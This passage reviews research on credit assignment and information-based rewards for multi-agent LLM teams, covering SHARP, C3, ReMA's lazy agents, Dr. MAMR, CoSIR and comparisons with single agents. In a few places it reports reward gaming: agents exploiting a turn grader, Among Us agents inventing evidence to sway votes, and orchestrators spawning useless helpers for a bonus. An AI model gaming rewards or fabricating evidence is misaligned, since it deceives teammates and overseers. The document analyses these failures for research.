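SHARP uses plain removal credit, despite having the Shapley value in its name, so it has the weakness described above. If two workers find the same fact, hiding either one's output changes nothing, and both get zero credit. Hiding a worker's output may also fail to remove its influence, because the planner's instructions to later workers can repeat what that worker found.

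Across four sets of search questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SHARP averaged 32.56%. MATPO, a similar planner and workers trained with only a shared reward, averaged 30.81%, and a solo agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.89%. The gain from credit assignment is therefore about 1.75 points. The paper's headline figure, 14.05%, is the relative improvement over the average of four multi-agent baselines, one of which had no training. The gain over MATPO was largest on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, where SHARP scored 50.76% and MATPO 47.00%, a difference of seven or eight right answers on 200 test questions.

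Computing credit for every worker nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

### Replacing a message: C3

Removing an agent shows whether the team does better with it than without it. But training requires knowing whether a particular message was better than the others the agent could have written in the same position.

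*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures each agent's contribution directly. Its method, C3, keeps the record of an attempt up to one message, has the agent write several alternatives to that message, and runs the rest of the team to the end from each. An alternative's advantage is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives.

In the two-agent team, a reasoner writes a plan and an actor uses it to solve the problem. C3 has the reasoner write two plans, and the actor attempts each one four times. Suppose three of the four attempts succeed with plan 1 and one succeeds with plan 2. Plan 1 gets an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and plan 2 gets −0.5. Each of the actor's answers is compared only with the other answers that used the same plan. A right answer with plan 1 gets 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, because two of the other three attempts were also right.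 The one right answer with plan 2 gets 1 − 0 = +1, because the other three failed. So the actor gets more credit for succeeding with a bad plan, and one careless answer no longer counts in full against a good plan.

Unlike AT-GRPO, which continues only from the alternative that looks best at the time, C3 continues from every alternative, so it doesn't rely on early scores to predict the final result.

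The method works only if the program can restore everything that affects the rest of the attempt. This is easy when agents only read each other's text, but not when one of them has sent an email or changed a live website. In the maze that Jha and colleagues used, the program would have to restore each agent's position and unread messages, and probably the timing of messages.

To check the accuracy of C3's credit, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative plans by running each one 16 more times. C3's ranking, from four runs per plan, had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference. A second set of 16 runs did only slightly better, at 0.73. A critic trained on C3's data predicted each plan's score without any new runs, and its correlation was 0.29. The critic was a small model trained on only 400 positions, but four times as much data did not close the gap.

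Credit becomes much harder to measure in long chains. Chen and colleagues took alternative versions of the first message in several kinds of team, ran each version four times, and checked whether the scores from two of the runs put the versions in the same order as the scores from the other two. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, and nine others act after it, so its choice of wording makes almost no difference to the final score. On their figures, it would take roughly a hundred runs per version, instead of two, to rank this agent's messages as reliably as those in the two-agent team.

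A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which uses a plain team reward, and 69.3% for MAPPO, which uses a centralized critic. Each method was run five times, with messages limited to 512 tokens. C3's gain over a plain team reward is the largest among these methods, and the repeated runs make it unlikely to be luck. On the three other tests, C3's leads over MAGRPO were too small to distinguish from chance.

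With the limit raised to 2,048 tokens, however, the untrained team already scored 88.5%. C3 raised this to 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. Much of the 8-point gain therefore probably came from learning to finish within a tight limit. C3 kept a clearer lead on AMC23, with 81.1% against 76.9% for MAGRPO and 78.3% for MAPPO, but each result comes from a single training run.

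C3 also uses relatively few tokens for a method that runs so many alternatives, because the attempts share their beginnings. Two plans with four answers each make 10 messages, while eight separate attempts make 16. Training with the longer limit used 120 million tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO. The saving would shrink if the last agent did most of the writing. The comparison did not include a trained solo agent, so it shows that C3 is a good way to train a team, but not that a team is better than a single trained agent.

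### How ReMA's reasoning agent stopped working

A *lazy agent* is a team member whose outputs have almost no effect on the result. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found one in ReMA, a method that trains two agents to solve mathematics problems in turns. A planner, which ReMA calls the meta-thinking agent, decides what to do next, and a reasoning agent is supposed to do it. The two agents share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts. Every turn gets the same credit, based on the final answer.

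One problem asked how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The planner did the whole calculation itself. It accounted for the repeated L but missed the second E, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent wrote nothing. The planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent submitted 2,520. A partner that counted the letters could have found the right answer, which is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

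Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by hiding one step from the model and checking how much its predictions for the next step changed. If they barely changed, the hidden step had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the planner's influence grew and the reasoning agent's fell almost to zero.

The pair scored 75.0% on MATH500 before training and 74.4% after. The score rose to 75.6% with a prompt that told the reasoning agent never to give empty or trivial answers and told the planner to leave the calculation to its partner. These differences amount to three to six problems out of 500, so they are weak evidence that laziness itself hurt performance. A solo agent trained with ordinary GRPO beat the trained pair, which is better evidence that something was wrong.

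Zhang and colleagues blame lazy agents on a detail of the training formula. ReMA divides the update for each turn by the number of turns in the attempt. Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both succeed with an advantage of +1, one after two turns and the other after four. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the choices that led to the short attempt twice as strongly as those that led to the long one. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with a lazy agent did have fewer turns than the others.

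This explanation is incomplete, because the division also doubles the penalty for a short attempt that fails. Zhang and colleagues write that short failures are penalized less, but in their formula a weight of 1/2 gives a bigger penalty than a weight of 1/4. If short and long attempts at a problem succeed equally often, the advantages of each group average zero, and dividing them by the number of turns leaves that average at zero. The division gives short attempts more influence on training, so it would favour laziness on problems where lazy attempts already succeed more often than the rest. This could well be common when the planner can solve many problems by itself, since its successful attempts would tend to be short.

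### The Dr. MAMR remedy

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes to ReMA:

- It stops dividing by the number of turns.
- It adds a small bonus for influence. Because a single measurement is noisy and depends on the exact wording, the program averages the influence of steps with nearly the same meaning from different attempts.
- It lets the reasoning agent write a marker that discards its own earlier work and starts again. If the final answer is right, the agent earns a bonus when hiding the discarded work makes that answer more probable, and a penalty when it makes it less probable. If the final answer is wrong, the signs are reversed.

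They had first tried a simpler method in which a separate model graded the reasoning in every turn. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents exploiting the grader.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests, for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo agent, trained with GRPO | 45.70 | 55.08 | 58.05 |
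| Pair, prompts only | 30.63 | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Pair, trained with ReMA | 42.62 | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Pair, trained with Dr. MAMR | 48.07 | 58.43 | 62.49 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR turned a 3-point deficit against the solo agent into a 3-point lead. Part of the lead comes from two exams, where it amounts to one more right answer out of 30 and three more out of 40. On the other five tests, the lead averages 2.5 points.

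The solo agent is also an imperfect match for the pair. Models rarely start over on their own, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the pair on examples where GPT-4o had inserted mistakes followed by a restart. A solo agent could also learn to discard bad work. Even without training, a prompt allowing ReMA's reasoning agent to restart raised its scores by about 8 points on two of the tests.

Removing one change at a time suggests that all three help. The full method averaged 50.0% on four of the tests. That fell to 47.2% without restarts, 45.0% with the division by turns put back, and 43.6% without the influence bonus. The trained solo agent averaged 46.2% on the same tests, so the method seems to have needed the influence bonus to beat it.

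That makes it awkward that the formula for influence has the wrong sign. Dr. MAMR defines the influence of a step as

log(probability of the next step with this step hidden) − log(probability of the next step with it visible).

Suppose the next step has probability 0.5 when the agent can see the previous step and 0.1 when it can't. The previous step mattered, but its score is log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −1.6. A step that the next agent ignores scores 0. The method adds this score to the advantage with a positive weight, so as written it would reward steps for being ignored.

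The code probably uses the opposite sign from the printed influence formula, because the reasoning agent's influence rose during Dr. MAMR training, as intended. But anyone who implements the formula as printed would train agents to be lazy. The mistake may have arisen because the same order of subtraction is correct in the formula for restarts, which rewards the agent for discarding work that it is better off without.

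### Training a coordinator

A developer whose team has an orchestrator and sub-agents has to decide which of them to train.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5's agent swarm. It froze the sub-agents' weights and treated their reports like the results of any other tool. This avoids much of the problem of assigning credit. A swarm can reach the right answer despite a bad sub-agent, or fail despite a good one, so rewarding sub-agents for the final result would often reinforce the wrong behaviour. Freezing them also means the orchestrator can learn about sub-agents that don't change with every update.

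An orchestrator trained only on the final result can fall back to doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. The model can already work alone, and its first attempts at delegation often score worse, so training discourages delegation before the model has learned to do it well. Moonshot therefore added a bonus for starting sub-agents.

The bonus creates the opposite problem, *spurious parallelism*, in which an orchestrator launches helpers that do nothing useful in order to earn the bonus. A second bonus, for subtasks that sub-agents complete, makes this harder, although sub-agents can complete pointless subtasks too. Moonshot gradually reduced both bonuses to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

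It also measured the length of an attempt by its slowest path, which counts the orchestrator's steps at each stage plus those of the sub-agent that takes the most steps. If three sub-agents take ten steps each, they add ten steps to the total. If one takes thirty and the others stop immediately, they add thirty, the same as if the busy one had worked alone. Sub-agents that do no work therefore save no time, and a limit on the slowest path encourages the orchestrator to divide the work evenly.

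Frozen sub-agents can't learn to do their jobs better, for example by reporting what the orchestrator needs to know. SHARP trains the planner and the workers together, and its results suggest that giving both roles credit is worthwhile. On MuSiQue, the score rose from 47.0% to 47.6% with credit for the planner alone, to 48.0% with credit for the workers alone, and to 50.8% with both. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) go further and argue for giving the agents separate models, because a coordinator and its helpers see very different kinds of text.

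SHARP's planner earns a bonus based on the average credit of its workers, with negative credits counted as zero. If two workers each earn 1, the average is 1, and adding two useless workers cuts it to 0.5. This discourages the planner from starting workers it doesn't need, but also from having two workers check the same fact, since neither then earns any credit. Because negative credits count as zero, a worker that ruins the answer lowers the bonus no more than one that does nothing.

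In the trained SHARP team, hiding a worker's output left the score unchanged in 83% of cases. It turned a right answer wrong in 13% and a wrong answer right in 4%. Presumably, some of the workers that made no difference were redundant rather than useless, and others were working on questions the planner would have got right or wrong whatever they found.

### When unequal contributions are a problem

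Unequal contributions aren't always a fault. If one agent can solve an easy problem alone, the team saves tokens when the other agent does little. ReMA's idle reasoning agent was a problem because the pair did worse than a trained solo agent, not because the planner produced most of the text.

Some useful agents look idle most of the time. Suppose a reviewer checks twenty programs and finds a serious bug in one. Its removal credit is zero for the other nineteen, and if it writes only "no problems found", its influence on them is probably small too. The reviewer looks lazy in a small sample that misses the one attempt where it prevented a serious failure. Training on small groups of attempts could therefore teach a reviewer to stop reviewing, especially if the tokens it uses count against it.

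Influence also does not measure correctness. In the ELLIPSE example, the planner's wrong calculation was highly influential because the reasoning agent copied it. An agent could also gain influence by inventing an odd name for a variable. If its partner used the name, hiding the message would make the partner's next step very improbable, although the name contributed nothing to the solution. Dr. MAMR limits this problem by giving influence a weight of only 0.1 and correct answers a much larger reward.

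Chen and colleagues' experiments show that an agent's message can strongly influence a team's answer while barely improving its accuracy on average. They gave an untrained team of three agents 150 mathematics problems and measured how strongly the team's answer depended on which message the first agent wrote. On 52 of the problems, this influence was above average and the choice of message also affected the score. Deleting the first agent's message on these problems lowered the success rate by only 2 percentage points on average. The message made a large difference on individual problems, but the harm it did on some nearly cancelled out the benefit on others.

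A reward can avoid some of this by checking whether a message carries information that helps towards the right answer, and evaluators can use related causal tests on finished teams. Removal credit already depends on correctness, but only as the answer key defines it. One of SHARP's test questions asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not yet exist. The planner repeated this and was marked wrong. It gave the expected answer when the worker's report was hidden, so the worker's credit was −1.

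## Rewarding messages for the information they carry

A message can strongly influence a teammate without containing anything true or useful. Some researchers have therefore tried rewarding messages for what they add to their recipients' knowledge. A fact that helps an agent find the right answer counts only if the agent doesn't already know it. This is difficult to apply because it requires measuring what an agent knows.

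### Asking the agents what they believe

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a simplified version of Among Us. One of the five players is secretly an imposter who kills the other four, called crewmates. The crewmates discuss what they have seen and then vote on whom to eject. Before and after each message, the program measures the probability that each surviving crewmate would vote for the imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities. For example, if three crewmates each move from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.9. Sarkar and colleagues also trained crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard, which they call listening.

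Crewmates trained with both parts won about twice as many games as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of that gain came from listening, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. The crewmates also often made up evidence. The reward went to any message that moved votes towards the real imposter, and an invented sighting could do that as well as a real one.

### The rating table and the Bayesian evaluator

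In CoSIR (Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards), Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind C3, calculate for each agent what an ideal reasoner would believe if it had that agent's information. They do this instead of asking the agents what they believe. The task must be simple enough for this calculation.

A team must choose the best of four options. Each option has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. The program discards any table of ratings with a tie for first place. It gives each of two to four agents some of the 20 ratings, and the agents take turns writing messages in ordinary language. A parser, which combines fixed rules with an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, picks out the ratings that each message states or requests. In 45% of the training tasks, the ratings that every agent can see favour a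 wrong option, as in a hidden profile.

The *Bayesian evaluator* considers every complete table that fits what an agent has been told, treats these tables as equally likely, and finds the share in which each option wins. In a smaller table with two options and two attributes, suppose an agent knows that A's price rating is +1 and B's is 0, but doesn't know either quality rating. A's total could be 0, 1 or 2, and B's could be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine combinations, A wins six, B wins one and two are ties. Leaving out the ties, A is best with probability 6/7, or about 86%. The full table has about 3.5 billion possible versions, but a shortcut gives exact probabilities without listing them.

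*Team surprisal* adds up how unlikely the right option y* looks to each agent, given the information Kᵢ that agent i has:

team surprisal = −Σᵢ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ).

An agent adds 2 bits to the total if its information gives the right option a probability of 1/4, 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and 0 bits if its information makes the right option certain. The value of a message is how much it reduces this total.

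Suppose one agent in a team of three has a safety rating that its two teammates lack. Each teammate's information gives the right option a probability of 1/4 before the agent shares the rating and 1/2 afterwards. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. If the agent repeats the rating to them, their probabilities don't change, so the repetition is worth nothing.

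CoSIR gives this credit only for ratings, so "I prefer option A" earns nothing by itself. This is sensible because opinions can leave out information the team needs. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. Each correctly estimates a 50% chance that the connectors match. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can settle the question by exchanging the connector types. On 60 problems of this general kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, while forwarding the underlying facts gave 60.

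### Rewards for sharing, asking and using

At each turn, the model writes 16 candidate messages. The program scores them all and continues the conversation from one chosen at random. Each statement's reward applies only to the tokens that make that statement, so the padding around a useful fact isn't rewarded. When a message contains several ratings, the program divides their joint value using removal credit or, in some cases, the Shapley value.

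During training, each listener has a 30% chance of missing an ordinary message, so the program multiplies a statement's value by 0.7 and subtracts 0.01 for the effort of reading it. The two-bit message receives a reward of 0.7 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.39.

A question adds no information until someone answers it. CoSIR scores it as if a teammate who has the rating had replied truthfully to everyone, caps the score at two bits, and multiplies it by the chance that this teammate gets another turn. An agent loses 0.1 for requesting a rating that is already in its briefing, or for ignoring a question it could answer. Untrained models rarely ask useful questions, so Chen and colleagues add a few demonstrations for situations where asking would be the best move.

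To reward agents for using what they hear, the program also collects private answers. In each answer, an agent chooses one of the four options and calculates a total for every option. The score is the evaluator's probability for the chosen option plus the fraction of totals that correctly add up the ratings the agent knows. An agent can therefore still score well when its evidence leads it to a wrong option, and it gains little from a lucky guess.

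### Preventing invention and repetition

An agent could reduce team surprisal by inventing a rating that favours the right option. CoSIR therefore gives a positive reward only for a true rating that the speaker has in its briefing or has received from a teammate. An invented rating that misleads the listeners incurs a penalty equal to the harm it does, and any statement that the program flags as fabricated loses a further 0.04. An agent also can't gain reward by stating a false rating and then correcting it, because the program ignores the earlier error when it values the correction.

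An agent receives only the usual 0.01 penalty for passing on a teammate's false report in good faith. The penalty for repeating a known fact is the same, so agents have only a weak reason to stop repeating known facts.

True facts can also mislead temporarily. In the small example above, suppose both missing ratings are −1, so A wins by 0 to −1. If an agent learns only A's missing rating, the probability it gives A falls from 86% to 50%. Learning B's missing rating then raises it to 100%. If the reward punished agents for reporting A's rating, they would learn to hide facts that count against the leading option. CoSIR avoids this by never giving supported statements a negative information value.

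### Transfer to seven other tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B on 180 games each, which took about 15 hours per model. They tested the models on seven unfamiliar tasks, including HiddenBench, Silo-Bench and the split puzzles from Sun and colleagues. In SplitQA, which Chen and colleagues built, two of four agents each have one of the two paragraphs needed to answer a question.

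One control, Outcome-RL, used the same self-play but rewarded only the team's final result. Two other methods added model calls to each turn without training. In ToM, an agent first writes a private note about what its teammates believe, and in TalkHier, it drafts a message, gets it reviewed and revises it. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with standard deviations over four runs.

| | Before training | Outcome reward only | CoSIR | Better of ToM and TalkHier |
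|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | 64.2 ± 3.9 | 67.3 ± 4.8 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 4.2 |
| Silo-Bench | 63.5 ± 3.6 | 68.3 ± 3.5 | 68.9 ± 2.4 | 71.7 ± 4.0 |
| SplitQA | 57.5 ± 6.3 | 57.5 ± 3.0 | 60.0 ± 4.2 | 56.4 ± 1.8 |
| MathChat | 78.5 ± 2.0 | 79.6 ± 3.6 | 82.5 ± 2.2 | 82.0 ± 2.7 |
| BenchForm | 49.8 ± 1.0 | 51.8 ± 2.0 | 53.1 ± 0.4 | 56.8 ± 5.4 |
| Einstein Puzzles | 3.6 ± 0.7 | 4.3 ± 1.1 | 6.3 ± 1.3 | 5.4 ± 0.2 |
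| Split puzzles | 35.5 ± 7.4 | 35.0 ± 3.9 | 38.8 ± 4.4 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
| Sum | 352.60 | 363.72 | 384.44 | 364.65 (TalkHier) |

CoSIR's lead over the outcome reward is 20.7 points in total, or about 3 points per task. Most of the individual leads are small compared with the spread between test runs. The total is more convincing, since its standard error is about 6 points if the runs are independent. The two smaller models had similar total leads, of 23 and 25 points. But the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, and that variation could be larger than the variation between tests.

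Other methods did better than CoSIR on some tasks. TalkHier scored highest on BenchForm with all three models and on SplitQA with Qwen3-4B. In that SplitQA test, CoSIR answered one more of the 280 questions correctly than the untrained model. With Gemma, the outcome reward scored slightly higher than CoSIR on HiddenBench.

CoSIR scores all 16 candidate messages at each turn, whereas the outcome-reward version scores only the conversation that took place. CoSIR therefore gets much more feedback from the same number of games, which could explain part of its lead, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of what is rewarded. A fairer control would play the game to the end from each alternative message and compare the final scores, as C3 does.

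The seven tasks also differ in how much they involve teamwork. HiddenBench, which accounts for a third of the 32-point gain over the untrained model, has the same structure as many of the training games. In MathChat, the model works with a program that runs its code and returns feedback, and in BenchForm it gives a single answer under pressure from other agents' answers. These two tasks account for another 7 points, which better information sharing cannot explain because neither task involves a new discussion among trained agents.

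### What changed in the conversations

On HiddenBench, the share of private facts that Qwen3-8B agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%, while accuracy rose by 11 points. A small increase in disclosure has a larger effect when a team needs several facts. If four agents each disclose one fact independently at these rates, the chance of getting all four rises from 22% to 30%.

Comparing models makes this explanation less persuasive. Before training, Qwen3-4B disclosed 24.5% of its private facts, yet it scored 64.6%, about the same as Qwen3-8B. Perhaps its teams often succeeded without the missing facts. The disclosure measure may also have missed some disclosures, since it counts a fact only if at least 60% of its content words appear in the agent's message.

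Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini look for failures in conversations from three of the tasks, pooled across the three models. After training, the share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%. The share in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, and the share in which they went ahead without needed clarification fell from 36.4% to 32.0%. But GPT-5 mini judged that agents withheld information about as often as before (18.5% before, 18.7% after), and repetition remained at about 85%. The average number of kinds of failure per conversation barely changed, from 3.29 to 3.20.

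A conversation can count as withholding even if only one fact stays hidden, so this result doesn't contradict the rise in disclosure, but it suggests that the agents' habits changed only a little. Some of the gain in scores may have come from using information better. One Silo-Bench example shows how sharing information and using it can work together. Four agents had to count how often "delta" appeared among 16 words. The untrained agents exchanged counts without listing their words, and all four answered 18. In the trained team, one agent claimed to have no deltas but listed its words, two of which were "delta". A teammate noticed, and the team reached the right answer, 5.

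Chen and colleagues could have separated these explanations by training models with one of the three rewards removed, or by combining trained conversations with untrained decision-makers, as Park and colleagues did in TeamGym, but they did neither. They also report behaviour only for the untrained models and CoSIR, so the outcome reward alone might have changed the conversations in the same way.

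Even a complete message is useful only if the recipient can process it. Chu and Shen sent a model a compressed table of 1,024 entries and asked it to look one up. It was right in 22 of 25 cases, although the answer was always in the message. When its reasoning limit was raised eightfold, it was right in all 25. CoSIR's evaluator scores a message by what an ideal reader could learn from it, which may be more than the sender's teammates learn.

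### Imitating a planner in the Einstein Puzzles

A developer can also use examples to teach agents to share information and ask for it. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic logic puzzle for two agents, who must put four to six objects into the correct bins. Each agent has half the clues, such as "these two objects go in the same row", and can reach only part of the table. A planning program produced optimal and near-optimal games, and Peng and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate 1,000 of them.

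They trained separate versions with different kinds of communication. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it wrote out its reasoning:

| What agents could do | Puzzles solved | Sharing messages that were redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| Ask, and share only when asked | 56.7% | 0.9% |
| Share but not ask | 37.0% | 79.4% |
| Neither | 38.3% | – |

The agents learned from the planner's examples what a sharing message looks like, but not reliably when a partner needs one. A question solves much of this problem by revealing what the partner lacks. CoSIR's reward addresses it more directly by giving no credit for a fact the listener already has.

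The highest score, however, came from agents that couldn't communicate. Without written reasoning, silent Llama agents solved 84.7% of the puzzles, using about twice the minimum number of moves. They apparently tried placements until one worked. Agents can therefore solve the puzzle without communicating, so a high score is weak evidence that they communicate well. When 30 people played with the agents, they succeeded about equally often with silent partners (91.1%) and with partners that could share and ask (92.2%), but found the silent ones more confusing.

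Much of the agents' trouble came from the puzzle's rules. Peng and colleagues added a checker that looked at four possible actions and rejected those that broke a rule, repeated known information or conflicted with the clues. With no further training, the checker raised the success rate of agents that could share and ask for information from 58.7% to 89.3%.

No experiment compares imitation with CoSIR's rewards on the same task. CoSIR raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Einstein Puzzles to only 6.3%, far below what Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned models achieved. The models and test settings differed, but practice on the puzzle itself probably helped much more than skills learned from rating tables.

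### Turning a teammate's correction into token-level credit

CoSIR reduces each statement to a number, but a teammate's reply can also show which part of an earlier message was wrong. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents OPSD4MAS, which uses this detail. In one example, an agent treats 13 × 163 as 2,123. A teammate later points out that the product is 2,119 and that 2,123 is 11 × 193.

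After the attempt, a separate model extracts such facts from the messages that followed. The program then shows them to the model that made the mistake and calculates how likely it would have been to write its original message. The credit for each token is

log P(token | context and later facts) − log P(token | context).

If seeing the correction cuts the model's probability of writing "163" from 0.6 to 0.1, that token gets a credit of log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes the model less likely to write it. Tokens that the correction doesn't affect get a credit near zero. The model serves as its own teacher by scoring tokens with hindsight, and it needs no later facts after training. Ordinary GRPO runs alongside this process, and the weight on the token credit gradually falls.

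Teammates also make mistakes, so the method filters the facts. One filter gives the highest rank to facts that successful attempts at the problem followed and failed attempts violated. Another tests each fact by removing it, and keeps the fact only if it moves the message's probabilities in the direction that the GRPO advantage already favours.

For a Qwen3-4B solver and verifier, average scores on three mathematics competitions were:

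| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 49.6% |
| With teammates' raw messages | 33.2% |
| With extracted facts, unfiltered | 42.6% |
| With the first filter | 43.0% |
| With both filters | 64.9% |

Learning from unfiltered messages was much worse than ignoring them, and nearly all of the final improvement depends on the second filter. That filter selects facts that agree with the final score, so the method may work largely by spreading the usual reward more precisely over tokens. To test this, Wang and colleagues could train with facts from unrelated problems that pass the same filter. They tried unrelated facts only as hints to an already trained model, which scored 3 to 8 points higher with relevant facts.

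The three competitions have only 143 problems in total. The average gain over GRPO was 15 points on them, but only about 2.5 points on three larger tests. The study also has no trained solo agent for comparison, and the separate model that extracts the facts might add some knowledge of its own.

*MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model as the teacher. When two agents disagree, a program with access to the right answer identifies which one was at fault and passes this to the teacher, whose probabilities then determine the credit for each token. Pairs of 4-billion-parameter students outscored their 14-billion-parameter teacher working alone on all six coding and mathematics tests, though the pairs could revise their answers over several turns.

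### When nobody knows the full state

CoSIR can calculate the exact value of a message because the program has access to the complete table, the right option and what every agent has read. Most real work has no such table. If one agent tells another that a contract has an unusual termination clause, the message's value depends on what the recipient would otherwise have found, what else the contract contains and what the client wants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to assess information.

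Some methods for single agents require less information. *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on an earlier method, IGPO, which rewards each turn for raising the probability the model gives the correct answer. This requires an answer key but not the full state. *InfoPO* (2026) hides the feedback that an action produced and measures how much the probability of the agent's next action changes, so this part of its reward doesn't even need the answer key.

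Both methods rely on the model's own probabilities, which a false message can change as easily as a true one. In a team, a reward like IGPO's could reinforce convincing lies that lead to the right answer, as happened in Among Us. A reward like InfoPO's could reinforce any message that changes a teammate's behaviour, although InfoPO limits this risk by also rewarding success at the task.

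## Does the team beat the same agents working separately?

A team with better messages may still do no better than the same models working separately. The *coordination gain* is the team's score minus the best score the same agents can reach without communicating, given equal training, tokens and help in choosing the final answer. Many of the comparisons described so far leave out at least one of these conditions.

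### Five other explanations for a higher score

Suppose a team of three different models scores 70% on a test after training, and its members averaged 50% before training. The 20-point lead has at least five possible explanations besides coordination. Each row of this invented example adds one control to those above it.

| Explanation removed | What the team is compared with | Score | Team's lead |
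|---|---|---|---|
| None | An average member, untrained, one attempt | 50% | 20 |
| A stronger member | The strongest member | 55% | 15 |
| More training | The strongest member after equal training on its own | 60% | 10 |
| More tokens | The same agent with the whole team's token allowance | 62% | 8 |
| More attempts | The same tokens spread over independent attempts, with a majority vote | 65% | 5 |
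| Better answer selection | The same attempts, with the team's own method of choosing an answer | 67% | 3 |

The coordination gain here is 3 points. The size of each step depends on the order of the rows, so we can't conclude that training explains exactly 5 points of the lead. The last row doesn't depend on the order.

A gain this small is also hard to measure. If the team and the solo agents each attempt 200 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points. For a 3-point gain to be twice its standard error, each side would need to attempt roughly 1,900 problems, or fewer if both attempt the same ones.

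Best-of-N is stricter than the last row because it in effect assumes that a perfect judge picks from the solo agents' answers. A team that has to submit one answer can lose to best-of-N and still have a coordination gain.

### What happens at equal token budgets

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of prompted team the same limit on thinking tokens. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps for a chain of workers. The other teams solved subtasks in parallel, took different roles, debated, or answered separately and let a judge choose. These are the average scores for four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts:

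| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the teams beat the single agent only when the limit was 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. They may have won because the limit doesn't cover what an agent writes after thinking, and a team writes several such answers. With 10,000 tokens, three of the teams nearly matched the single agent, but none beat it. Agents also didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed. In a closer look at Gemini-2.5-Flash, the single agent used only about half as many thinking tokens as the sequential team.

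Tran and Kiela explain the result with the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If C is everything one agent can read, M is a message written from it and Y is the right answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarizing a document for a colleague can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal reader of C therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

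The argument is limited because real models aren't ideal readers. A mathematics problem determines its own answer, so C contains all the information before any agent starts work. The difficulty is in the calculation, and the inequality doesn't show whether one agent or several will calculate more reliably. Tran and Kiela allow for imperfect reading. The sequential team overtook the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

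Two 2025 studies of debate, both cited in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), reached similar conclusions. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li) found that a majority vote over the agents' first answers accounted for most of the benefit credited to debate. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that none reliably beat a single agent.

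A team can do worse overall than a single agent and still solve some problems that the agent misses. In Tran and Kiela's analysis of 1,175 questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash got 389 right as a single agent and 337 as a sequential team, but the team got 72 questions right that the single agent got wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either system had one would raise the score from the single agent's 33% to 39%, without any communication between the two systems.

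### Teams that learn how to organize themselves

Pappu and colleagues tried to rule out selection by comparing their teams with a perfect chooser. Their main team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, all with fixed weights. The team learned written strategies that specify who takes part in each phase of a discussion, what role each member has and what the others can see.

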